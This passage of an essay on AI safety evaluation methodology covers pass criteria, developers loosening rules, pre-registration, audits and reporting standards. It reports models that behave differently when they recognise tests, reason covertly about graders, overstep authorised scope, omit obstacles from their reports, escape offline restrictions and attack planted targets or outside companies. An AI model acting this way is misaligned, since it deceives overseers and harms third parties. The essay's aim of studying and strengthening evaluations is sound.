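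Anthropic has previously loosened rules after failing to meet them. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ended. Its new policy extended the interval to six months. Some evaluations had also not been designed to show the safety buffer that the old policy required, and the new policy replaced that buffer with a more general requirement. Anthropic explained that rushing made tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate such a buffer with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and the company deserves credit for listing its own failures, but a rule has little force if a developer can relax it after failing to meet it.

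In July 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research. Under the new wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration. As with CB-2, the explanation is reasonable, but the change excludes a case that someone could have counted under the earlier wording.

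Signs that a pass criterion may have been gamed include a revision shortly before or after a close result, a new definition that excludes the kind of evidence the latest model produced, and the lack of a verdict under the old definition. The timing of a change can't prove a motive.

### When the model recognizes the test

Even if the developer does nothing to game a test, a model that recognizes the test and behaves better will have a lower failure rate in it than in real use. Suppose a model fails on 1.0% of harmful requests when it takes them to be real, but on 0.1% when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the test prompts, its measured failure rate will be 0.55%, just over half the rate in real use.

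Models can often distinguish evaluations from real use. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Opus 4.8, when asked, did so with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Without being asked, it mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.3% of cases in one evaluation and 1.2% in another, so this problem may be much worse for some evaluations than others.

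Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change behavior. Anthropic tried to measure the effect by suppressing patterns inside Opus 4.8 associated with recognizing tests. Deception and cooperation with misuse increased moderately. But in one case, suppressing an unrelated pattern as a control reduced the model's comments about tests by roughly as much. The experiment may therefore have disturbed the model in other ways, which makes its results hard to interpret.

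Developers can't solve this problem just by reading the model's written reasoning. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity in a sample of episodes and found signs of such reasoning in about 0.5% of them. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and the second includes some harmless cases, but they suggest that a model can take a grader into account without mentioning it.

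More realistic tests, replays of real tasks, and monitoring after release can help, but none guarantees that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. A pass is therefore weaker evidence when a model often recognizes tests, especially if its developer hasn't checked whether recognition changes the results.

### Advance registration and hidden tests

Before testing, a developer could register its pass criterion, comparator, groups, prompts and planned number of runs with an outside body. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the prompts would let others confirm later that the developer hadn't changed the prompts, without revealing them. Rerunning a test or redrawing the groups would then visibly depart from the plan.

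In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance for its capability thresholds, arguing that they could miss new risks or be too cautious. It also said that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. This is the main difficulty with specifying tests in advance, and the objection is fair given how quickly models have saturated capability tests.

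A register can allow for this if developers may amend their plans but must explain each change. For the first model tested after a change, the developer would publish verdicts under both the old and new rules. This would take little extra work for a harm test, where both verdicts use the same count. For a threshold like CB-2, experts would have to answer two questions instead of one, but they would already have most of the evidence. Registration can't make a lenient criterion strict, however, so a limit that permits lying in 49% of cases is just as weak if the developer registers it a year ahead.

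Hidden tests protect against training on the questions. Dyno Therapeutics has never published the sequences and objectives in the two CB-2 tests it runs with Anthropic, so a model can't have learned them from public data. But a hidden test becomes less secure with use. An evaluator that can't run a closed model on its own computers has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer may be able to record them. A developer that tries 27 versions on the same hidden test can also pick the best score without seeing a question.

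Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. An independent body could review the questions in confidence and publish them when it retires the test. Reserving some prompts for a final test, run only once on each model, would limit both leaks and repeated attempts.

### Outside evaluators and mandatory audits

An outside evaluator can choose tests that the developer would rather avoid and question the developer's interpretation of the results. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2, a judgment Anthropic holds "with some uncertainty." But the review notes that the decision relied heavily on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. It also criticizes Anthropic for not disclosing any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it gave outsiders early access to assess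 other risks.

The reviewers saw only public evidence, so their agreement is a limited check. An evaluator with access to the private data could learn more, but a developer that chooses the evaluator, pays it and controls its access has considerable influence over it. Short deadlines before a release can also leave too little time for thorough testing.

Illinois Senate Bill 315 requires audits, which prevents a developer from skipping one when it expects a bad result, but an audit's value depends on what the auditor has to check. Anthropic's policy calls for an outside review about once a year, limited to whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes." The board must approve changes to the policy, and Anthropic must publish them by the day they take effect. Under these terms, an auditor could find that the company followed the procedure for revising CB-2 without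 assessing whether the revision was wise.

Auditors would be more useful if they could also compare each new threshold with the old one, inspect unpublished results and repeat a sample of tests. Someone would still have to check the auditors. New York City's consumer agency missed potential problems in hiring-tool audits, which suggests that a legal requirement does little without competent enforcement.

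### Publishing every run

Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, which would prevent providers from hiding their worse scores. They also want it to limit how many versions a provider can test at once, for example to three. After the study, the leaderboard, then called LMArena, said it would publicly log all changes to its methods from September 2025 (LMArena, 2025). But a log of methods doesn't show how many private scores a company has chosen not to release.

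Publishing every safety test result would be difficult because developers run many small tests while they are still fixing errors, and some results could help people build weapons. Requiring developers to publish every failed experiment might also discourage them from looking for problems. Developers could instead give an independent body the full record and publish the number of completed runs, the range of scores and the reason for excluding any run.

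The rule would have to define, before testing begins, what counts as a run. Otherwise a developer could call an unfavorable result a trial of the software and leave it out of the count. A reasonable definition would include any completed test of a version the developer was considering for release, even if the developer later found a mistake. The developer could then mark the result as invalid, as OpenAI effectively did when it corrected its HealthBench scores, and publish the corrected result beside it.

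## Reporting the result and deciding what follows

After counting its failures honestly, a developer still has to turn the count into a verdict and act on it. If the only verdicts are pass and fail, it has to treat an unclear result as one or the other. With a third verdict, inconclusive, it can report that the data don't settle the question.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

To choose among the three, the tester compares a range of plausible failure rates with the target. The top of the range is the upper bound described earlier. The bottom is the matching lower bound, the rate below which this many failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The model passes if the whole range is below the target and fails if the whole range is above it. If the target lies inside the range, the result is inconclusive.

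| Model B's results | Failures | Observed rate | Range | Verdict at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 18 of 3,000 | 0.6% | 0.39% to 0.89% | Inconclusive |
| English | 9 of 2,400 | 0.375% | 0.20% to 0.65% | Inconclusive |
| Spanish | 4 of 500 | 0.8% | 0.27% to 1.8% | Inconclusive |
| Hindi | 5 of 100 | 5.0% | 2.0% to 10.2% | Fail |

These ranges are a little narrower than the 95% intervals given earlier, because here each bound has its own 5% chance of error.

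If the developer treated inconclusive results as passes, it would reward small tests, just as the "not significantly worse" rule does. With 100 prompts, a model with a true rate of 1%, twice the target, would avoid failing about 92% of the time. Treating inconclusive results as fails would reject most models that narrowly meet the target. Under the three-verdict rule with 3,000 prompts, a model with a true rate of 1% would fail about 92% of the time, and a model exactly at the target would get an inconclusive result about 93% of the time.

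Developers might treat an inconclusive result as permission to release a model. To prevent this, they can decide before the test what will follow from such a result. For a grave harm, it could have the same consequence as a fail until they have better evidence. For an ordinary harm, they might release the new model if they have shown that the old one is worse.

The developer could also run more tests, but that can be expensive. If Model B's true failure rate is 0.6%, the developer would need about 33,000 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the model misses the target. The developer might do better to spend the money on improving the model.

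### Model B's report

A short report on Model B could read:

> Model B gave harmful responses to 18 of 3,000 independent prompts, with one response per prompt (0.6%, range 0.39% to 0.89%), which is inconclusive against the 0.5% target. It failed in Hindi, with 5 harmful responses to 100 prompts (5.0%, range 2.0% to 10.2%). The English and Spanish results are inconclusive. Model B meets the rule that its failure rate must be less than 0.1 percentage points above Model A's. The test did not cover other languages or repeated attempts at the same request.

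The report gives a failing result for Hindi and an inconclusive total, so the developer needs a rule for which one decides the release. If any failed language blocks the model, the total doesn't matter. Even if only the total counts, the developer still knows that Hindi speakers face a serious problem.

The developer could release Model B in English and Spanish and keep Model A for Hindi, but it would have to test Model A in Hindi first. Model A's overall rate is 1.0%, but its rate in Hindi might be worse than 5%. The developer could also train Model B on the kinds of Hindi request that it got wrong, then test it again with new prompts.

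### How Anthropic handles doubt

Uncertainty is harder to handle in capability tests, where no count of failures can decide the result. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has crossed CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the threshold anyway, because the model is generally more capable than earlier models that Anthropic already treated that way. The resulting safeguards include classifiers that screen use in real time, controls on who can be exempt from the classifiers, a bug bounty program, and security against theft of the model's weights.

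The relative harm of the two possible errors supports this precaution. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. By Kaur's reasoning about releases, the developer should then add the safeguards once the odds of danger exceed 1 to 100, which can happen long before it can prove whether the model is dangerous. The extra burden is also small if the developer already has the safeguards in place for earlier models.

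Precaution has drawbacks. Safeguards block some requests from legitimate researchers, and the developer has less reason to find out whether the safeguards are necessary. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant safeguards already exist. That saves effort, but outsiders then learn less about how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. A developer can also end up reporting a precautionary assumption as a finding. In its summary, Anthropic says it judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed discussion it says only that the model may cross the threshold.

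Anthropic instead used the label "inconclusive" for the harmful manipulation test described earlier, which appeared too easy and used simulated people. The label is reasonable if models that could manipulate real people and models that couldn't would both score in the threshold range, because the score then wouldn't distinguish between them.

But the simulated people were part of the test's design. If a high score with simulated people proves little, the developer could have said so before the test, and readers may suspect that it would have treated a low score as reassuring. An inconclusive result also leaves the earlier estimate of the risk unchanged, so a developer that thought there was a 5% chance of danger before the test should still think so afterwards and decide on safeguards accordingly.

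The evidence on CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare experts in developing novel weapons, was mixed too. In one exercise, five teams of biologists and specialists in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease experts, and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one expert team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

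This result is some evidence that the model crossed the threshold, because it suggests that the model made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise. But five teams are far too few to show that generalists did as well as experts, and a crop disease is only a stand-in for a weapon. In separate tests, no expert rated the model's help as comparable to a world-leading specialist's. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, but kept the extra limits on biology research it had introduced for Mythos 5. The decision seems sensible, though "inconclusive, with safeguards" might have described it more plainly than "not crossed."

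### Tests that block the next step

A blocking test is one that a model must pass before the developer can take the next step. OpenAI introduced blocking alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra, along with a period of restricted use, before making the model widely available to its own staff as a coding agent. It also paused internal work that didn't meet its new safeguards.

A test that only controls public release would come too late to prevent damage a model does before then. Earlier in the summer, for example, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while taking part in a cybersecurity test.

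A blocking test limits a company's discretion only if the company has already set what counts as failing. OpenAI gives no pass mark in its description of its new rule. A model that fails will presumably take the same tests again after more training, so the developer also needs new tests to check that the model has improved more generally.

Even a perfect result should be reported with its limitations. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target in the surrounding test software, outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. It expanded its discussion of such limitations six days after publishing the card.

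Like any clean result, this zero is stronger evidence the more attempts it is based on. An upper bound calculated from it wouldn't apply to a different kind of temptation.

When Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI restricted the model instead of blocking it. Before the release, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would initially be able to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. The GPT-6.2 models later reached the same threshold and were also restricted instead of blocked.

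### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of internal test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Jain said it had problems staying within the scope that users had authorized and accurately telling them what work it had done.

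Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so. However, it had become less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorized behavior. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company planned to keep the underlying model for further training.

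All three accounts draw on the same Wall Street Journal report, so they don't confirm one another, and none gives a numerical criterion. Jain's "bar" sounds like a fixed standard, but the reports also emphasize that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, which suggests a non-regression rule. Under that rule, the next model would have to match GPT-6 Astra, while a fixed standard might be stricter or looser.

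OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* is dated November 17, 2026. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work."

That resembles one of the faults that held back GPT-6.1. The new models may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, or the fault may be milder. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI accepted a lower one. Mowshowitz is also wary of the similar scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, and he expects test results to become more misleading over time.

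OpenAI still deserves credit for shelving GPT-6.1. It gave up a planned launch because of how the model behaved, even though the model had improved in other ways. If OpenAI had stated a pass criterion, it could have shown that it was holding later models to the same standard.

OpenAI's broadest halt that month followed an incident rather than a test result. Mint reports that on September 20 an agent in training, which was supposed to be offline, reached a public chatbot. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. A plan for what follows a test should also cover failures that monitoring finds, including how quickly someone must stop the work.

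### Thresholds without an automatic pause

Anthropic's policy links thresholds to safeguards more directly than to pauses. Anthropic evaluates each model against the policy's thresholds, then judges whether the company's safeguards keep the remaining risk low. Crossing the CB-1 threshold doesn't automatically stop work, since Anthropic already treats several models as having CB-1 capabilities and has continued to train and release more capable ones.

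Anthropic reports the judgment in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies each release and explains whether the new model changes the overall assessment. Periodic risk reports cover all the company's models together and describe the safeguards more fully. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons as low but "still not negligible."

The argument for this approach is that risk depends on safeguards as well as capability. A capable model with effective controls may be safer than a weaker one without them, and an automatic pause would not account for this. But the case for release then depends on evidence about the safeguards rather than on the capability test. If a developer releases a model because its classifiers work, it should report their failure rate as carefully as the model's capabilities.

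It also leaves open how much risk would be too much. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic went ahead with the release, which may have been right, but a scale of words is useful as a pass criterion only if the developer states which word would stop a release.

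### What a report should contain

Readers can assess decisions like these only if the developer publishes enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Kaur offers a 22-field template for red-team tests that found no harmful responses, to be completed for each model and each category of harm.

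| Subject | STREAM | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the result | Which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out | The strongest claim that the test supports |
| Amount of data | Number of test items and runs, with a measure of uncertainty | Exact failures and trials, what counts as a trial, correlation between related prompts, upper bound |
| Testing method | Model version, active safeguards, how testers drew out the model's ability | How often the method succeeds against unsafe models and acceptable ones |
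| Comparison | Human performance, or a reason for using something else | The smallest difference the test was designed to detect, and its power |
| Judgment | What would disprove the conclusion, and any notable disagreements | The cost of a false pass relative to a delay, and the odds of danger before the test |

The answer to STREAM's question about safeguards can change how a result looks. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, described earlier, GPT-6 Astra caused unintended harm in 3.4% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18.8%. When OpenAI gave both models its policy on when to ask for confirmation, as it does by default for users, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. Astra's rate was less than a fifth of Sol's without the policy but more than a third with it. A report that didn't specify the configuration could make the difference between the models look larger or smaller, depending on which rates it gave.

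It is just as useful to ask about disagreements. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting boundaries, but Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations. Both findings could be correct, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, but someone who saw only one would be misled.

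McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state how long they had to interpret the results before deployment. An evaluation that finishes the night before a launch is unlikely to change the decision to deploy. If details could help an attacker, they recommend that developers give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

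Kaur's template is better for judging the strength of a harm test because a reader can check the arithmetic. She asks for an upper bound calculated from the actual counts and a second that accounts for related prompts. The second should come from a statistical model of the clustering, since the effective sample size is only an approximation.

Kaur says that laboratories already have all the data her template requires. That is plausible for the numbers of failures and trials, but less plausible for an attack method's success rates. To measure those rates, a developer needs both an unsafe model and an acceptable one to attack, and Kaur concedes that the rate for an acceptable model is hard to estimate.

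Following either document when reporting a weak test does not make the test better. STREAM covers how well an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is, so a developer could answer all of its questions for a benchmark that resembles no real threat. For a harm test, Kaur's counts and STREAM's questions about interpretation would be a good minimum to report.

A report should also list severe failures that testers could reproduce, separately from the failure rate. Kaur points out that testers can tell from a reproduced failure, but not from a clean test, whether the model is capable of producing the output at all. If the testers' method would yield such a finding by mistake only 1% of the time, one reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 100.

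### What a clean test permits a developer to claim

Kaur's "claims ladder" matches the size of a test to the strongest claim the test supports. The table gives the number of independent prompts a model must answer without a failure. Each column assumes a different failure rate for an unsafe model and counts half that rate as acceptable.

| Claim | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% |
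|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below a calculated upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds that the model is unsafe have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| An unsafe model had less than a 5% chance of this result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds have fallen by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds have fallen by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

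Suppose a model passes all 520 AdvBench prompts. If a 1% failure rate would be unsafe, the developer can claim that the odds of danger have fallen by a factor of 10. If 0.01% would be unsafe, the developer can claim only an upper bound of about 1 in 174 on the failure rate. Kaur wants developers to publish that bound instead of reporting that they observed no harmful responses.

The ladder's weakness is that someone has to choose which unsafe-rate column to use. With the same data, a developer that picks 1% can make a much stronger claim than one that picks 0.01%. A developer should therefore choose and justify the unsafe rate before testing, as it would for a fixed target.

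The table covers only tests without failures, but the same method works for Model B. Its 18 failures in 3,000 prompts lower the odds that its true failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 13. The developer can't claim that Model B meets the 0.5% target, because the verdict on that target was inconclusive, but it has fairly strong evidence that the model's failure rate is below 1%.

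### How published reports measure up

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials, presumably the Claude 2 result of 4 in 328 described earlier. None of the documents reported the correlation between related results.

The review is small, and it covers some older practice because it includes the 2023 model card for Claude 2. But the missing figures are among the easiest to supply, since a developer that publishes a failure rate must already know the number of failures and the number of trials.

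Recent cards meet some of the other requirements. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests and keeps a dated log of changes to the Astra card. Anthropic states which versions of Mythos 5.1 it used in its biology tests and reports the disagreement among its chemistry experts. The largest gap may be in the basic counts rather than the explanations around them.

### A checklist in order of work

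1. Name the harm, the version of the model with its safeguards, and what counts as one trial.
2. Choose the target, margin or reference system, and give the reason for it.
3. Decide what a pass, a fail and an inconclusive result will each trigger, both overall and for each group.
4. Calculate how many independent prompts the test needs, and fix the rule for stopping.
5. Register the plan with an outside body before testing.
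6. Record every completed run, and have people check the grader's labels.
7. Calculate a range for the total and for each group, allowing for related prompts.
8. Publish the counts, ranges, verdicts, exclusions and disagreements, with the strongest claim that the data support.
9. Carry out the planned consequence, and monitor real use for failures that the test missed.
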